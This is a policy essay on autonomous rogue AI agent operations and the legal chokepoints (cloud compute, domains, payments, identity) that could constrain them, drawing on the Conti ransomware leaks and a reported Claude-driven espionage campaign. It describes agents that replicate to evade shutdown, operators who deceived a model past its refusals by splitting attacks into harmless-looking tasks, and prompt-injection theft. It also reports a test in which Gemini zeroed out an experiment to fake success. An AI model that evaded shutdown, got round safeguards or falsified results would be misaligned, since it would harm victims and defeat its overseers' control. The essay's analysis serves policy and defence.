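# Legal Chokepoints That Autonomous Rogue AI Operations Would Still Need

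## Rogue AI operations and the costs of working outside the law

A rogue AI operation is a set of AI agents that pursue an activity no person directs or authorizes, and that obtain their own resources to keep going. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can take actions such as running code, sending messages, opening accounts and spending money. A rogue operation could commit the crimes of a gang, such as fraud, theft or extortion, without any gang members. This matters because police and prosecutors often investigate organized crime by arresting a member, offering leniency, and using what that person tells them to reach people higher up. Criminal firms give up a lot to protect themselves against informants, which is one reason they stay small.

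Even if a rogue AI needs no accomplices, the law can still cut it off from things it needs, mainly those it has to buy. Its agents run on computers that somebody owns and reach victims through accounts and web addresses that companies issue. They also need some way to pay and be paid, and may need a legal name to sign for any of this. Most of the suppliers are lawful businesses that have to obey court orders. Whether cutting off these supplies would stop a rogue operation or only keep it small and poor is disputed.

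### What makes an operation rogue

The closest term in the research literature is "rogue replication". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, uses it for agents that copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown until they form a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task and runs without authorization from any principal (the person or organization an agent acts for). This definition doesn't require crime or malice. The framework offers little remedy, because although a deploying organization can cap population, resources and total spending beforehand, no party has the authority to shut the agents down everywhere once they are out of its control.

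A human criminal who uses AI is a different case, however much of the work the AI does. Someone who has agents write phishing messages still picks the targets, pays the bills and keeps the proceeds, and the police can arrest them. The distinction is less clear when the person stops supervising the AI. A developer might release an agent with instructions to earn money, then lose interest and never learn that it has moved from freelance work into fraud. That operation has gone rogue because no person directed or authorized the fraud, although prosecutors could still look for the developer.

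Agents can also go badly wrong without obtaining any resources of their own. The OpenAI agents that broke into the networks of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without any human's approval, but their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) never left OpenAI's computers. As the newsletter Hyperdimensional pointed out, somebody there could ultimately have shut them down. Such agents have no bills to pay, so they need no service that a bank or cloud company could refuse.

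### Agents that pay their own way

Some agents might support themselves and break no law. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. They attach four properties to it:

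- Operational independence: the agent performs tasks, including running programs and dealing with online services, without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money, computing credit or paid services to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself across different infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
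- Adaptive capability: it can change its behavior, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

The definition of a self-sovereign agent does not mention crime, and whether such agents would turn to it is guesswork so far. The Hyperdimensional post supposes that many would, because agents competing for online piecework would bid its price down to subsistence, and crime sometimes pays better. Qu and colleagues also say that an agent optimizing for revenue may find spam or phishing more profitable than the harmless work its developer intended, and that training it to respect the law reduces this risk without removing it. There is little evidence of how much agents can earn legally. One developer claimed on LinkedIn that his agent published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, but this is a self-report, and $200 would not rent much hardware. Given this uncertainty, Hyperdimensional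 argues that banning all self-sovereign agents would be a mistake, because it would shut law-abiding agents out of legal work and leave them only illegal work.

Qu and colleagues arrange the path from ordinary software to full self-sovereignty in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Uses tools and carries out long tasks, while a human sponsor supplies accounts, computing and money | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the credentials |
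| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds and spends its own funds, and expects to earn at least what it costs to run | The host or account provider shuts it down, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Sets up new copies of itself, passes on its keys and memory, and resumes work | Takedowns that come faster than new copies |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code, and tests the changes | No single company or authority, according to Qu and colleagues |

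The law can constrain agents most effectively at Level 2, where an agent can have money but still depend on one particular host or on an account that only a verified customer may hold. Qu and colleagues call this dependence a "choke point". At Level 3, copies at many providers are supposed to remove it. They conclude that centralized control by cloud companies, platforms or governments "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread itself over several providers and countries, and a cryptocurrency wallet frees it from any one sponsor. They infer this from what the separate parts can do, and nobody has yet observed an agent combine them and survive.

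Even if this argument is right, it is compatible with the law making rogue AI operations less common, and reducing prevalence is most of what law enforcement has ever managed to do. Illegal bookmaking still exists, for example, but research has found that the law has kept bookmakers small.

### Why illegal firms stay small

In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), the economist Peter Reuter found that many small firms, a good share of them marginal and short-lived, ran New York's illegal bookmaking, loansharking and "numbers" games (lotteries). In the 1970s, people commonly believed that the Mafia controlled these businesses. Reuter drew on police files, confiscated records and interviews with police, prosecutors and informants. One group of sports bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed because it could not identify and coerce all the other bookmakers its customers could turn to.

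Reuter's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (National Institute of Justice, 1985) explains that when a product is illegal, courts do not enforce its sellers' contracts, the police may seize the business's assets whenever they find them, and everyone who takes part risks arrest and prison. These conditions create costs of illegality, which are the expenses and limits an enterprise bears because the law is against it and will not protect it.

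The risk of arrest affects a criminal firm mainly through what its employees could tell the police. Police will usually let a minor participant go free in return for evidence against a bigger one, so the more an employee knows, the more dangerous he is to his boss. The boss has several defenses, all of them expensive. He can split the firm into small groups that know very little. A heroin wholesaler, for example, may hire the people who dilute his product through an agent so that they never learn his name. He can pay above the market for loyalty. He can cultivate a reputation for violence, but then even honest employees will want extra pay for the risk of being punished by mistake. He can hire relatives, but he has only so many. Reuter expected that, as a result, criminal firms would have higher management costs for any given workforce and lose any savings from putting many people to work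 in one place.

Reuter thought credit was possibly the most significant influence of all. A legal firm borrows against audited accounts and collateral that a court would hand to the lender. An illegal firm keeps as few records as it can, no reputable auditor would sign them, and its lender cannot monitor the collateral without joining the business. The loan is in effect a loan to one man, who may be dead or in prison when it falls due. The firm therefore has to grow out of its own profits. This matters little to a heroin importer, who may double his capital with each successful deal, but it seriously limits a numbers bank, which has a modest cash flow and needs reserves of perhaps six months' gross earnings. An illegal business is also worth little without its founder, so it seldom keeps growing after he dies or goes to prison.

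Illegality also keeps criminal firms local. Advertising alerts the police as well as customers, and a criminal cannot sue a rival who copies his brand. A boss has trouble watching or punishing an agent in a distant city, and each new city adds another police force to evade. Transporting goods requires couriers who know the risks and charge for them. One former pilot testified that he earned $60,000 for flying a small planeload of marijuana.

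In Reuter's theory, illegality makes firms smaller than they would be if the trade were legal, but the theory does not predict their absolute size, and he did not quantify the separate factors. He also allowed for exceptions. Where a single police agency has sole jurisdiction and can be bribed, it can in effect license a monopoly. Bookmaking in Miami around 1950 appears to have been under central control, which rested partly on corruption and partly on a monopoly over the wire service that every bookmaker needed.

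An AI without staff has no employees who could inform on it. Police can still seize its servers or freeze its accounts, whether or not a person is behind them, and no court will enforce its illegal contracts either. Whoever controlled the Miami wire service controlled the trade, which suggests another constraint, since a law-abiding business can also control an input of this kind.

### Chokepoints and gatekeepers

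A chokepoint is an input that an operation needs and that a few suppliers who are subject to the law can refuse to provide or can cut off. A gatekeeper is a lawful business that controls a chokepoint, such as a bank, a cloud provider or a registrar (a company that sells domain names).

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses "gatekeeper liability" for liability that the law places on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. It belongs to a wider family of rules that includes the responsibility of accountants and lawyers for their clients' frauds, and proposals to punish employers who hire people with no right to work. These parties are useful to law enforcement because the wrongdoer needs them, though none of them is the main wrongdoer or beneficiary. The idea applies fairly well to AI, since a gatekeeper can stop serving an account without finding the culprit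 or deciding whether the culprit is a person.

According to Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, technology platforms almost entirely escape liability for the bad actors who use them. Courts and legislatures feared that liability would chill innovation, and they assumed that platforms had enough reasons of their own to police their users. A bank that is legally required to check who its customers are is therefore a tighter chokepoint than a platform that is only allowed to, even if both could close an account within the hour.

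*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why most traffic in global networks of finance and information ends up passing through a few hubs, such as the SWIFT system for messages between banks or the Visa and Mastercard networks. New participants tend to connect where many others already have, and a service often becomes more valuable as more people use it. Leaving a hub is then hard unless everyone else leaves too. A state with power over the hubs can watch what passes through them (the panopticon effect) or limit or punish their use by others (the chokepoint effect). Both matter for a rogue AI, because a gatekeeper who quietly keeps an account open for a week may learn more about the operation than one who closes it at once.

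Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use network hubs in this way only if it has effective jurisdiction over them and domestic institutions that let it use them. In their two case studies, the United States, with its allies, met both conditions for financial messaging and could cut off whole countries. It could gather information through the internet, but it had no institutions that would let it demand that other states be cut out of the network. This gives some reason to doubt that web hosting would work like banking, although registrars and hosts can drop a single customer, which is a much smaller act than cutting off a country. A footnote adds that goods that many suppliers sell, and that need no network infrastructure, are unlikely to develop hubs at all. How well the theory fits rented servers therefore depends heavily on whether they are more like a payment network such as Visa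 or a commodity such as wheat.

Weaponized interdependence is a theory about states that coerce each other. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the condition by the bargaining advantage it gives. With a rogue AI there may be no one to bargain with, in which case chokepoints could only be used to deny it access.

Denial would have to work through one or more of five dependencies:

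- Computing power. Large models need a lot of it for as long as they run. Hyperdimensional calls the need to find and pay for it the sole intrinsic limit on how far agents can replicate; the other limits are ones that people would have to build.
- Cloud accounts, through which customers rent computing power and storage from the companies that own the machines.
- Domain names, the web addresses at which customers or victims find a site.
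- Payments, in and out. Qu and colleagues expect agents to rely on cryptocurrency, because whoever holds a wallet's keys controls the money and no bank has to verify a person first.
- Legal identity. An AI has no birth certificate and no legal standing. As *The Agent Economy* (2026) has it, an agent without a legal entity as sponsor cannot use traditional financial services or enter binding agreements, and a shell company or trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. In an earlier evaluation that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) summarizes, models could set up cloud servers and write self-propagating programs, but they fell short of full replication and had particular trouble with identity checks.

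In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that fully self-sovereign agents still did not exist. They knew only of partial ones, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and most of these relied on a single source of income. The Hyperdimensional post, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, also described the first truly sovereign agents as still to come, but said the most advanced systems might well have the necessary abilities already.

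## Which costs of illegality automation removes, and which it adds

Reuter's evidence came from bookmakers and loan sharks of the 1970s. The best records of a digital criminal firm come from Conti, a largely Russian-speaking ransomware gang. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. In late February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Twitter account began publishing the gang's internal chats. For *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) read 168,624 of the messages and traced the 666 Bitcoin addresses in them. Their work shows what a criminal employer spends on people, and so roughly what an AI operation without employees could save.

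### What Conti's people cost

Conti had departments for programming, testing, hacking and human resources. In July 2021 a manager called "Mango" told the boss, "Stern", that the gang had 87 salaried employees, up from 62 twelve days earlier (Krebs on Security, 2022). One budget in the chats gives Mango's teams $146,294 a month for 81 people, or about $1,800 each. Gray and colleagues traced $31.2 million in expenses over the whole period, including $21.9 million in salaries.

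Conti probably gave up more to its affiliates, outsiders who used its software to break into victims' networks and took a share of the ransom. In the ransoms that Gray and colleagues could see split between two wallets, Conti kept between 5% and 40%, most often 20%, and the affiliate got the rest. An AI operation that did its own break-ins could keep the whole ransom.

The share of the pay that was a premium for risk is harder to estimate. The security company Mimecast puts average pay at about three times the average Russian salary, but that compares programmers with workers in general. Readers of the crime forums where Conti advertised jobs at $2,000 a month complained that it was recruiting "galley slaves".

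Conti could pay so little partly because some of its recruits didn't know whom they worked for. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022) describes a programmer, "Zulas", who had probably written the core of the gang's Trickbot malware without knowing what it did. His manager told him it was a system for analyzing advertisements. Stern told a colleague that a coder works on one module without seeing the whole, and that Conti offers him a raise when he works out what it is. So the risk premium went to those who found out. Stern claimed that most of them stayed, though he was describing his own management.

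Hiring was laborious too. Recruiters searched Russian job sites and removed names from CVs to hide candidates' identities from their future bosses, though they sometimes forgot. Stern offered coders a bonus of a month's salary for bringing in a friend. The work was monotonous and turnover was high. After each security breach, the gang dismissed many junior staff as a precaution and then had to replace them.

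Automation removes almost all the costs of recruiting and paying staff. A second copy of a model has the same skills as the first, so it needs no interview, and it earns no wages. Conti's staff sent much of their pay to Gemini and Binance, cryptocurrency exchanges that run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which gave investigators a way to trace them.

Automation saves less by removing the need for violence. The bosses Reuter described could threaten employees they could not sue, but Check Point Research found that Conti fined people (one lost $100 over a missed payment) and, when fines failed, threatened to dismiss them. An AI operation needs none of these measures inside its own ranks. It is worse off than a gang when dealing with outsiders, because a supplier who takes its money and delivers nothing need not fear a lawsuit or a beating. Automation also doesn't reduce the illegality markup.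 In at least one case Conti had to pay a third party a hefty premium to buy a security product for it, and an AI would presumably have to do the same.

### How much of the work AI has taken over

These savings depend on AI being able to do the work. The most detailed account of AI doing such work is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic found the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

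GTG-1002 built a framework around Claude that broke each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate Claude agents, tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. It mostly used standard security tools that anyone can download. Anthropic attributes 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to the AI. It infers this from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second.

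People still chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorized the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Claude also made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check whatever it told them. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It would be a bigger obstacle for a rogue operation, which would have only other copies of the model to check its claims.

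Outsiders doubted Anthropic's account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it a "marketing stunt", and the security expert Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces others would need to check it. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa said that ordinary scripts could have been similarly efficient and that the 90% figure was hard to accept.

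These criticisms weaken the percentage more than the description of who did what. Mitrokotsa herself thought the AI had mapped networks, written exploits and collected passwords while people supervised the critical decisions. Anthropic has an interest in the story and is the only party that saw the evidence, so 80 to 90 percent is best read as "most of the hands-on work".

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, down to lone individuals. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. A suspected affiliate of the extortion collective ShinyHunters used agents for nearly all the work of stealing login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. A Russian espionage group had AI register its domain names, set up its servers, and rebuild its malware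 whenever a security product detected it.

Routine administration was one of the Conti ransomware gang's weak points. Several times a week, somebody in its chats begged for money to pay overdue bills for servers and domains. In September 2020 an employee admitted that the gang had forgotten to renew a domain and had probably lost its infected computers as a result. AI agents would be less likely to forget a renewal, but they would still have to pay the bills.

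A spy agency chooses its own targets because it wants particular secrets, whether or not an AI could choose them for it. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how well agents would choose targets with no one directing them, and they don't show that only the last 10 or 20 percent separates these operations from a rogue one.

GTG-1002's operators still had to deceive the agents doing their work, more or less as Conti deceived Zulas. Claude is trained to refuse harmful work, so the operators told it that they were testing clients' defenses, and they gave each agent a fragment that looked harmless on its own. Fear of prison made some of Conti's staff write that they wanted out. That fear doesn't restrain a model, but trained refusal partly takes its place, though it may be a weaker restraint. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, by Purcell, Köbis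 and colleagues, builds on earlier experiments in which people asked AI agents for profitable misconduct more readily than they asked humans, and the AI agents complied more often.

### Informants, thieves and successors

The February 2022 Conti leak came from a Ukrainian security researcher who had never been a Conti affiliate, according to the opening article of the series by Krebs on Security (2022). Many people took it for the work of a disgruntled member, but it is not an example of the informant problem. Lyngaas's *‘I can fight with a keyboard’* reports that the researcher told CNN he had first got into the gang's systems in 2016 and had quietly passed information to European police for years. He went public after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Because he got in as an outsider, a gang made only of software would have been just as exposed to him.

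Conti did have a real insider leak in August 2021, when an unhappy affiliate posted its training manuals and the addresses of some of its servers on a crime forum. Automation would have prevented that leak, as well as the arrest of Alla Witte, a programmer whom US authorities accused of working for Trickbot. Conti's managers planned to pay for her lawyer, partly out of loyalty and partly to try to learn what the investigators knew. But loyalty within Conti had limits. Alex Holden of the cybersecurity firm Hold Security pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that the gang had Ukrainian members when it sided with Russia.

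Automation removes most of what the police can offer in exchange for information. In May 2022 the US government offered up to $10 million for information on Conti's members, and in 2023 the US and UK sanctioned seven named people linked to Trickbot. *Notorious Conti and Trickbot Ransomware Operators Exposed in Massive Data Leak* (Apostol, 2025) reports that an anonymous leaker identified the person known as Stern as Vitaly Kovalev in 2025, and that German police later corroborated this. A rogue AI operation has no human operator like Stern for an informant to identify.

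Theft by insiders falls for the same reason, but theft by outsiders probably rises. Attackers already hijack other people's AI agents by planting instructions in text the agents will read (prompt injection), and Anthropic's 2026 report lists this among the methods of opportunistic criminals. An agent with a wallet is an obvious target, and a rogue agent can't report a theft to the police.

Automation makes succession easier. Even human gangs sometimes manage it better than Reuter's theory suggests. Conti grew out of an earlier ransomware gang, Ryuk, with money left over from it, and Trickbot took in the remaining members of the Dyre group after its takedown in 2015. In both cases, though, largely the same people carried on. To continue, an AI operation needs only a copy of the model, the notes, and the keys to its money. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude's notes already let operators resume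 work after interruptions and hand it to one another. But if the authorities seize the only set of keys, the new copy can't access the money.

The last burden that automation can remove is secrecy inside the firm. Conti hid employees' names from their managers and the purpose of the work from some employees. After police took down Emotet, another malware service it relied on, Conti made everyone choose new nicknames and passwords. Copies of a model can share everything with each other at no extra risk, unless someone else is reading their messages.

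### Computing bills, logs and identical copies

Running a trained model, called inference, costs money for every hour of use. Mango's Conti payroll of $146,294 a month for 81 people comes to about $200 an hour around the clock, so machines that did the same work would save money only if they cost less than that.

The timing of costs also matters. Conti paid salaries twice a month, after people had done the work, and it paid affiliates only when a victim paid. Computing costs the same whether or not any victim pays. An AI operation therefore trades a cost that rose and fell with income for one that doesn't, and it can't get the bank loan that a legal firm could use to get through a bad month.

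The second new cost is the written record that agents leave. The illegal firms Reuter described kept as little as possible in writing. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude wrote files on the services it had found, the passwords and data it had taken, and the progress of the attack. Agents need such notes for long work, because a model carries nothing from one session to the next except the text it receives. Encrypting the notes gives limited protection, since the agent must be able to open them. Anyone who seizes a working machine may get both the notes and the key, and so a fuller account of the operation than a courier or bookkeeper could give.

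Identical copies can also fail all at once, as ordinary malware has. Krebs on Security reports that in September 2020 the US National Security Agency took control of Trickbot, the network of infected computers that Conti used, and ordered every machine to disconnect from its controllers. The order also disabled the machines' built-in way to recover. Because every machine followed the same rules, one order worked on all of them, and the gang needed several weeks to rebuild.

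Investigators can fool many copies of one model more easily than they can fool many human staff. A message that misleads one copy will probably mislead most of the others, while a story that satisfies one person may make another suspicious. Mixing models from several developers, as Hyperdimensional expects swarms of agents to do, would help less than it seems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) written for one language model often works on many others.

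Copies of a model might also share a reputation. Hyperdimensional suggests a possible scheme in which one agent's crime would blacklist every self-sovereign copy of the same model. The post acknowledges that in practice the threshold would have to be much higher than one crime, and the scheme requires an identity system that does not exist.

### The provider as witness

A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, so the provider can see every instruction and answer as they happen and can report the work, as an informant would. After detecting the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic took ten days to map it. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned the organizations under attack, and coordinated with the authorities.

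In some ways the AI provider is a better witness than a gang member, because police don't need to catch it in a crime or offer it leniency, and it watches many operations at once. Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigators. It can also learn a lot about a single customer. Its September 2026 report gives the language of one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, three of his aliases, the number of servers he rented, and the mistakes that exposed them.

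An AI provider's records can still be incomplete or misleading. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of its own model, so an operation that divides its work among several providers shows each of them only a part. The GTG-1002 attackers avoided detection for a while by splitting their work into small tasks that looked harmless, until the persistence of the attack exposed it. The name on the account may also be false or belong to someone else. For about three weeks, criminals in the ShinyHunters cases used an access key stolen from one victim to attack others.

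An experiment by Purcell and colleagues gives some support for relying on observers of this kind. Participants directed a human or an AI agent in a game of reporting die rolls, where dishonest reports could cost a charity money, and the researchers concluded that third parties who can blow the whistle can contain the harm. A laboratory game with small stakes is weak evidence of how quickly a company will act against a paying customer. Even so, for an operation on a hosted model, the provider restores much of the informant risk that eliminating employees removed. No provider watches an open-weight model, whose files are public, though whoever owns the hardware can still shut it down.

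### Whether copies would betray one another

Models sometimes report wrongdoing without being asked. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* put agents into staged cases of misconduct and counted how often they told outsiders, such as regulators, without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rate varied widely between model families. In a May 2025 run of SnitchBench, a test of the same tendency, the developer Simon Willison got a model to write up a fictional drug trial in which the company was reporting 15 serious adverse events while internal documents showed at least 102.

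A model can also secretly work against the operation using it. In a 2026 test that Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science blog, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in a simulated AI laboratory, replaced part of an experiment with zeros so that the run looked successful. It admitted this only when the testers asked directly. Several other models also interfered with the work but disclosed it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers could train models to investigate and report misconduct, since agents inside an organization can read its files and messages. It is unclear whether current systems could do this well.

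In all of these tests, the suspect was a person or an organization, so the results may not apply to one AI copy reporting another. A copy lacks the usual reason to betray its partners, because police can't offer it a shorter prison sentence. A copy that wants its goal to succeed may not mind being shut down, as long as other copies carry on.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice when they face the same facts. If a model is inclined to report fraud, the first copy to see the fraud will probably report it, and the operation ends early. The operations that last would then consist mostly of copies that don't report. Different instructions and histories could still lead two copies to different choices. A swarm that mixes models avoids some shared failures, but its members are less able to predict what the others will do.

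I expect capture to matter more than defection.

Police who seize one agent and its notes can restart it repeatedly, ask it the same question in many ways, and compare the answers. Gemini's admission under direct questioning suggests that this would sometimes work. Police could also send messages in the captured copy's name, which the other copies would have little reason to doubt.

### One human courier

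Automation removes the risk of informants only if the operation never needs a person. An otherwise automated operation might hire a courier to collect goods it bought with stolen card numbers, and that courier could inform on it. The closest evidence on how this might go is Conti's experience with recruits who didn't know what they were part of.

Hiring a person to handle parcels brings back several of the old costs. The operation has to find him and decide whether to trust him. It may try to hide from him that the work is illegal, but Gray and colleagues found that Conti's workers often wondered why their employer paid in cryptocurrency, spoke only through encrypted messages and had no name. If he works it out, he may demand more pay. He can also keep the goods. An AI can't have him beaten up, so it must hold back his pay, send only parcels it can afford to lose, or accept some theft.

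If police catch a courier working for an autonomous AI operation, they can offer him a deal, but he has never met anyone else involved. His only contacts are an account that sends instructions and a wallet that pays him. He can still give police both, along with the delivery addresses. Police can then ask the company that provides the account who opened it and what else it has been used for, and they can have the courier report a successful delivery that never happened.

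The damage from a courier's arrest depends on what he shares with the rest of the operation. If the whole operation uses one account and wallet, his arrest could bring it all down, but if he has his own, the operation loses one courier and a few parcels. This is the old defense of splitting a firm into small groups that know very little. It has a drawback here too, because each group needs its own accounts from suppliers who may ask for identification.

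### The costs compared

| Cost | What automation does | What remains or takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and affiliates' shares | Removes most of them | Computing bills, and checks on the AI's errors |
| Recruitment and vetting | Removes them | Both return with any hired human |
| Informants | Lowers the risk | A hosted model's provider, seized copies, hired humans, intruders |
| Theft by insiders | Lowers it | Outsiders who hijack an agent that holds money |
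| Violence in place of courts | Removes the need inside the operation | No way to enforce deals with outsiders |
| Fear of prison | Removes it | Trained refusal, which operators have got round by deception |
| Succession after an arrest | Lowers the cost | Loss of the keys, money or notes |
| Secrecy inside the operation | Removes most of it between copies | Hiding the work from a hosted model and its provider |
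| Illegality markup on supplies | Leaves it | The same markup |
| Inference paid by the hour | Adds it | Due whether or not any victim pays |
| Detailed logs | Adds them | One seized machine may expose the whole operation |
| Copies that fail alike | Adds the risk | Mixing models helps only partly |
| The provider as witness | Adds it for hosted models | Absent if the operation runs an open-weight model itself |

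## When a dependency limits an operation: tests and a worked example

If a supplier refuses to serve a rogue AI operation, the operation might end, or it might lose an hour finding another supplier at a slightly higher price. Five tests give a rough idea of which outcome to expect. A more exact answer needs figures for what the operation earns and spends.

### Five tests of a chokepoint

A chokepoint binds an operation if it stops it, caps its size or raises its costs. It is more likely to bind if the following are true:

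- The operation needs the input continuously. Once an agent has downloaded an open-weight model, it needs nothing more from the publisher, and nobody can take the files back. The owner of a rented machine can switch it off any day.
- Few suppliers sell the input. What counts is how many of them decide separately. Thirty resellers who all rent from one company and must follow its rules amount to one supplier.
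- The suppliers can see misuse. A bank sees who pays whom. A company that rents out bare machines may notice little until a victim complains.
- The law reaches the suppliers, which means that a state can both find them and require something of them. This can change quickly. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported that Washington was about to restrict data centers worldwide that give Chinese firms remote access to advanced chips.
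- Substitutes are scarce or dear. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster of AI chips to buying drugs, and it was describing lawful customers.

An operation can escape a chokepoint that passes four of these tests. For example, a supplier might have no competitors, watch its customers closely and obey every court order, but its refusal would still achieve little against an operation that needed it only once.

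Shortages also affect how careful suppliers are. A supplier with a waiting list can turn away an odd customer without losing business, while one with idle machines has more reason to overlook anything odd. The Business Times described data centers across Asia that had idle machines and were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

### Stopping, capping and raising costs

Stopping an operation means ending it, which takes more than closing one account. An operation is capped if it survives but can't profitably grow past some size, as happened to New York's illegal bookmakers. If a chokepoint only raises costs, the operation pays more for the same input, as Conti did for a security product, and may carry on much as before.

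The number of takedowns measures none of these effects. A host that closes a thousand accounts a month may have ended a thousand operations or only inconvenienced one. The same refusal can also affect two operations differently, because the price rise it causes may bankrupt a poor operation while a rich one hardly notices.

### Breaking even and replacing losses

Qu and colleagues give two conditions that an agent must meet to keep itself running without a sponsor. The break-even condition is that its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least covers its operating cost:

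expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

Tools are the outside software and services the agent pays to use. Cloud covers servers and storage, and transaction fees are the price of moving cryptocurrency. Retries are the money the agent wastes on failures, which could be a large expense. Qu and colleagues report that leading agents succeeded at only about 2.5% of the work on the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects. At that rate, an agent pays for the computing on about 40 jobs for each one that earns a fee, though newer models may do much better.

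Qu and colleagues argue that it is enough for the agent to be profitable at a few narrow tasks, or only occasionally.

The replacement condition is that new instances appear faster than takedowns remove them. An instance is one running copy of the system, together with the machines it uses. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment on a similar situation, in which an automated process periodically scales down agents' services to reclaim resources. Unlike that process, a cloud company can also refuse the next application from a customer it has banned.

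An operation can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. It might replace its instances quickly but run out of money paying for them, or make plenty of money on each instance but be unable to open new accounts as fast as it loses old ones.

### What a takedown costs

The two conditions can be combined by putting a price on takedowns. Each one destroys whatever the operation spent on setting up the instance, such as prepaid rent, the price of an account, and the computing time that went into arranging it all. If this loss is S dollars and an instance lasts T days on average, takedowns cost S/T dollars per instance per day. An instance pays its way if

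R − C(1 + m) − S/T > 0

where R is its daily revenue, C is its daily running cost at lawful prices, and m is the illegality markup, so that m = 0.25 means paying 25% extra.

The five tests relate to different parts of this formula. T is shorter when suppliers can see misuse and have a legal duty to act on it. Scarce substitutes raise m, and may raise S if each new account takes more money or effort to obtain. The formula assumes that the operation can always buy a replacement for S dollars. If nobody will sell it one at any price, the operation ends when its last instance shuts down.

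Suppose an instance earns $700 a day and uses eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models), which the operation rents at $2.50 an hour each, or $480 a day in total. Suppose also that the operation loses $1,000 with each takedown.

At lawful prices, the instance earns $220 a day more than its chips cost, so it repays its $1,000 setup cost if it lasts more than 4.5 days. A 25% markup raises the chip cost to $600 a day and cuts the surplus to $100, so the instance has to last more than 10 days. With the same markup and a $3,000 setup cost, it has to last more than 30 days.

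With a 50% markup, the chips cost $720 a day, which is more than the instance earns. The instance then loses money however long it lasts, even if nobody takes it down. The highest markup this operation can bear is about 46%.

Speeding up takedowns matters most when they are already fast. With S at $1,000, cutting an instance's average life from 40 days to 20 costs the operation an extra $25 a day, while cutting it from 10 days to 5 costs an extra $100. A supplier that cuts its response time to complaints from six weeks to three therefore adds little to the costs of an operation like this one.

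### The example at current prices

The assumed $2.50 an hour is somewhat low for late 2026. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, was $2.74 an hour in mid-October. The median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53, but EconoTimes warns that the two figures come from different data and can't be compared directly. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

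The table keeps the other assumptions (revenue of $700 a day and a loss of $1,000 at each takedown) and changes only the price of the chips.

| Price per GPU-hour | Eight GPUs for a day | Days an instance must last, no markup | Days it must last, 25% markup | Largest markup it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (assumed) | $480 | 4.5 | 10 | 46% |
| $2.74 (completed rentals) | $526 | 6 | 24 | 33% |
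| $3.53 (median advertised) | $678 | 45 | Never pays | 3% |
| $4.50 (Nebius) | $864 | Never pays | Never pays | None |

At $4.50 an hour, the operation loses $164 a day on each instance even if it pays the market price. The example therefore depends heavily on that price, which has been changing and has nothing to do with law enforcement. H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026, and rents for the newer H200 rose 160%, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

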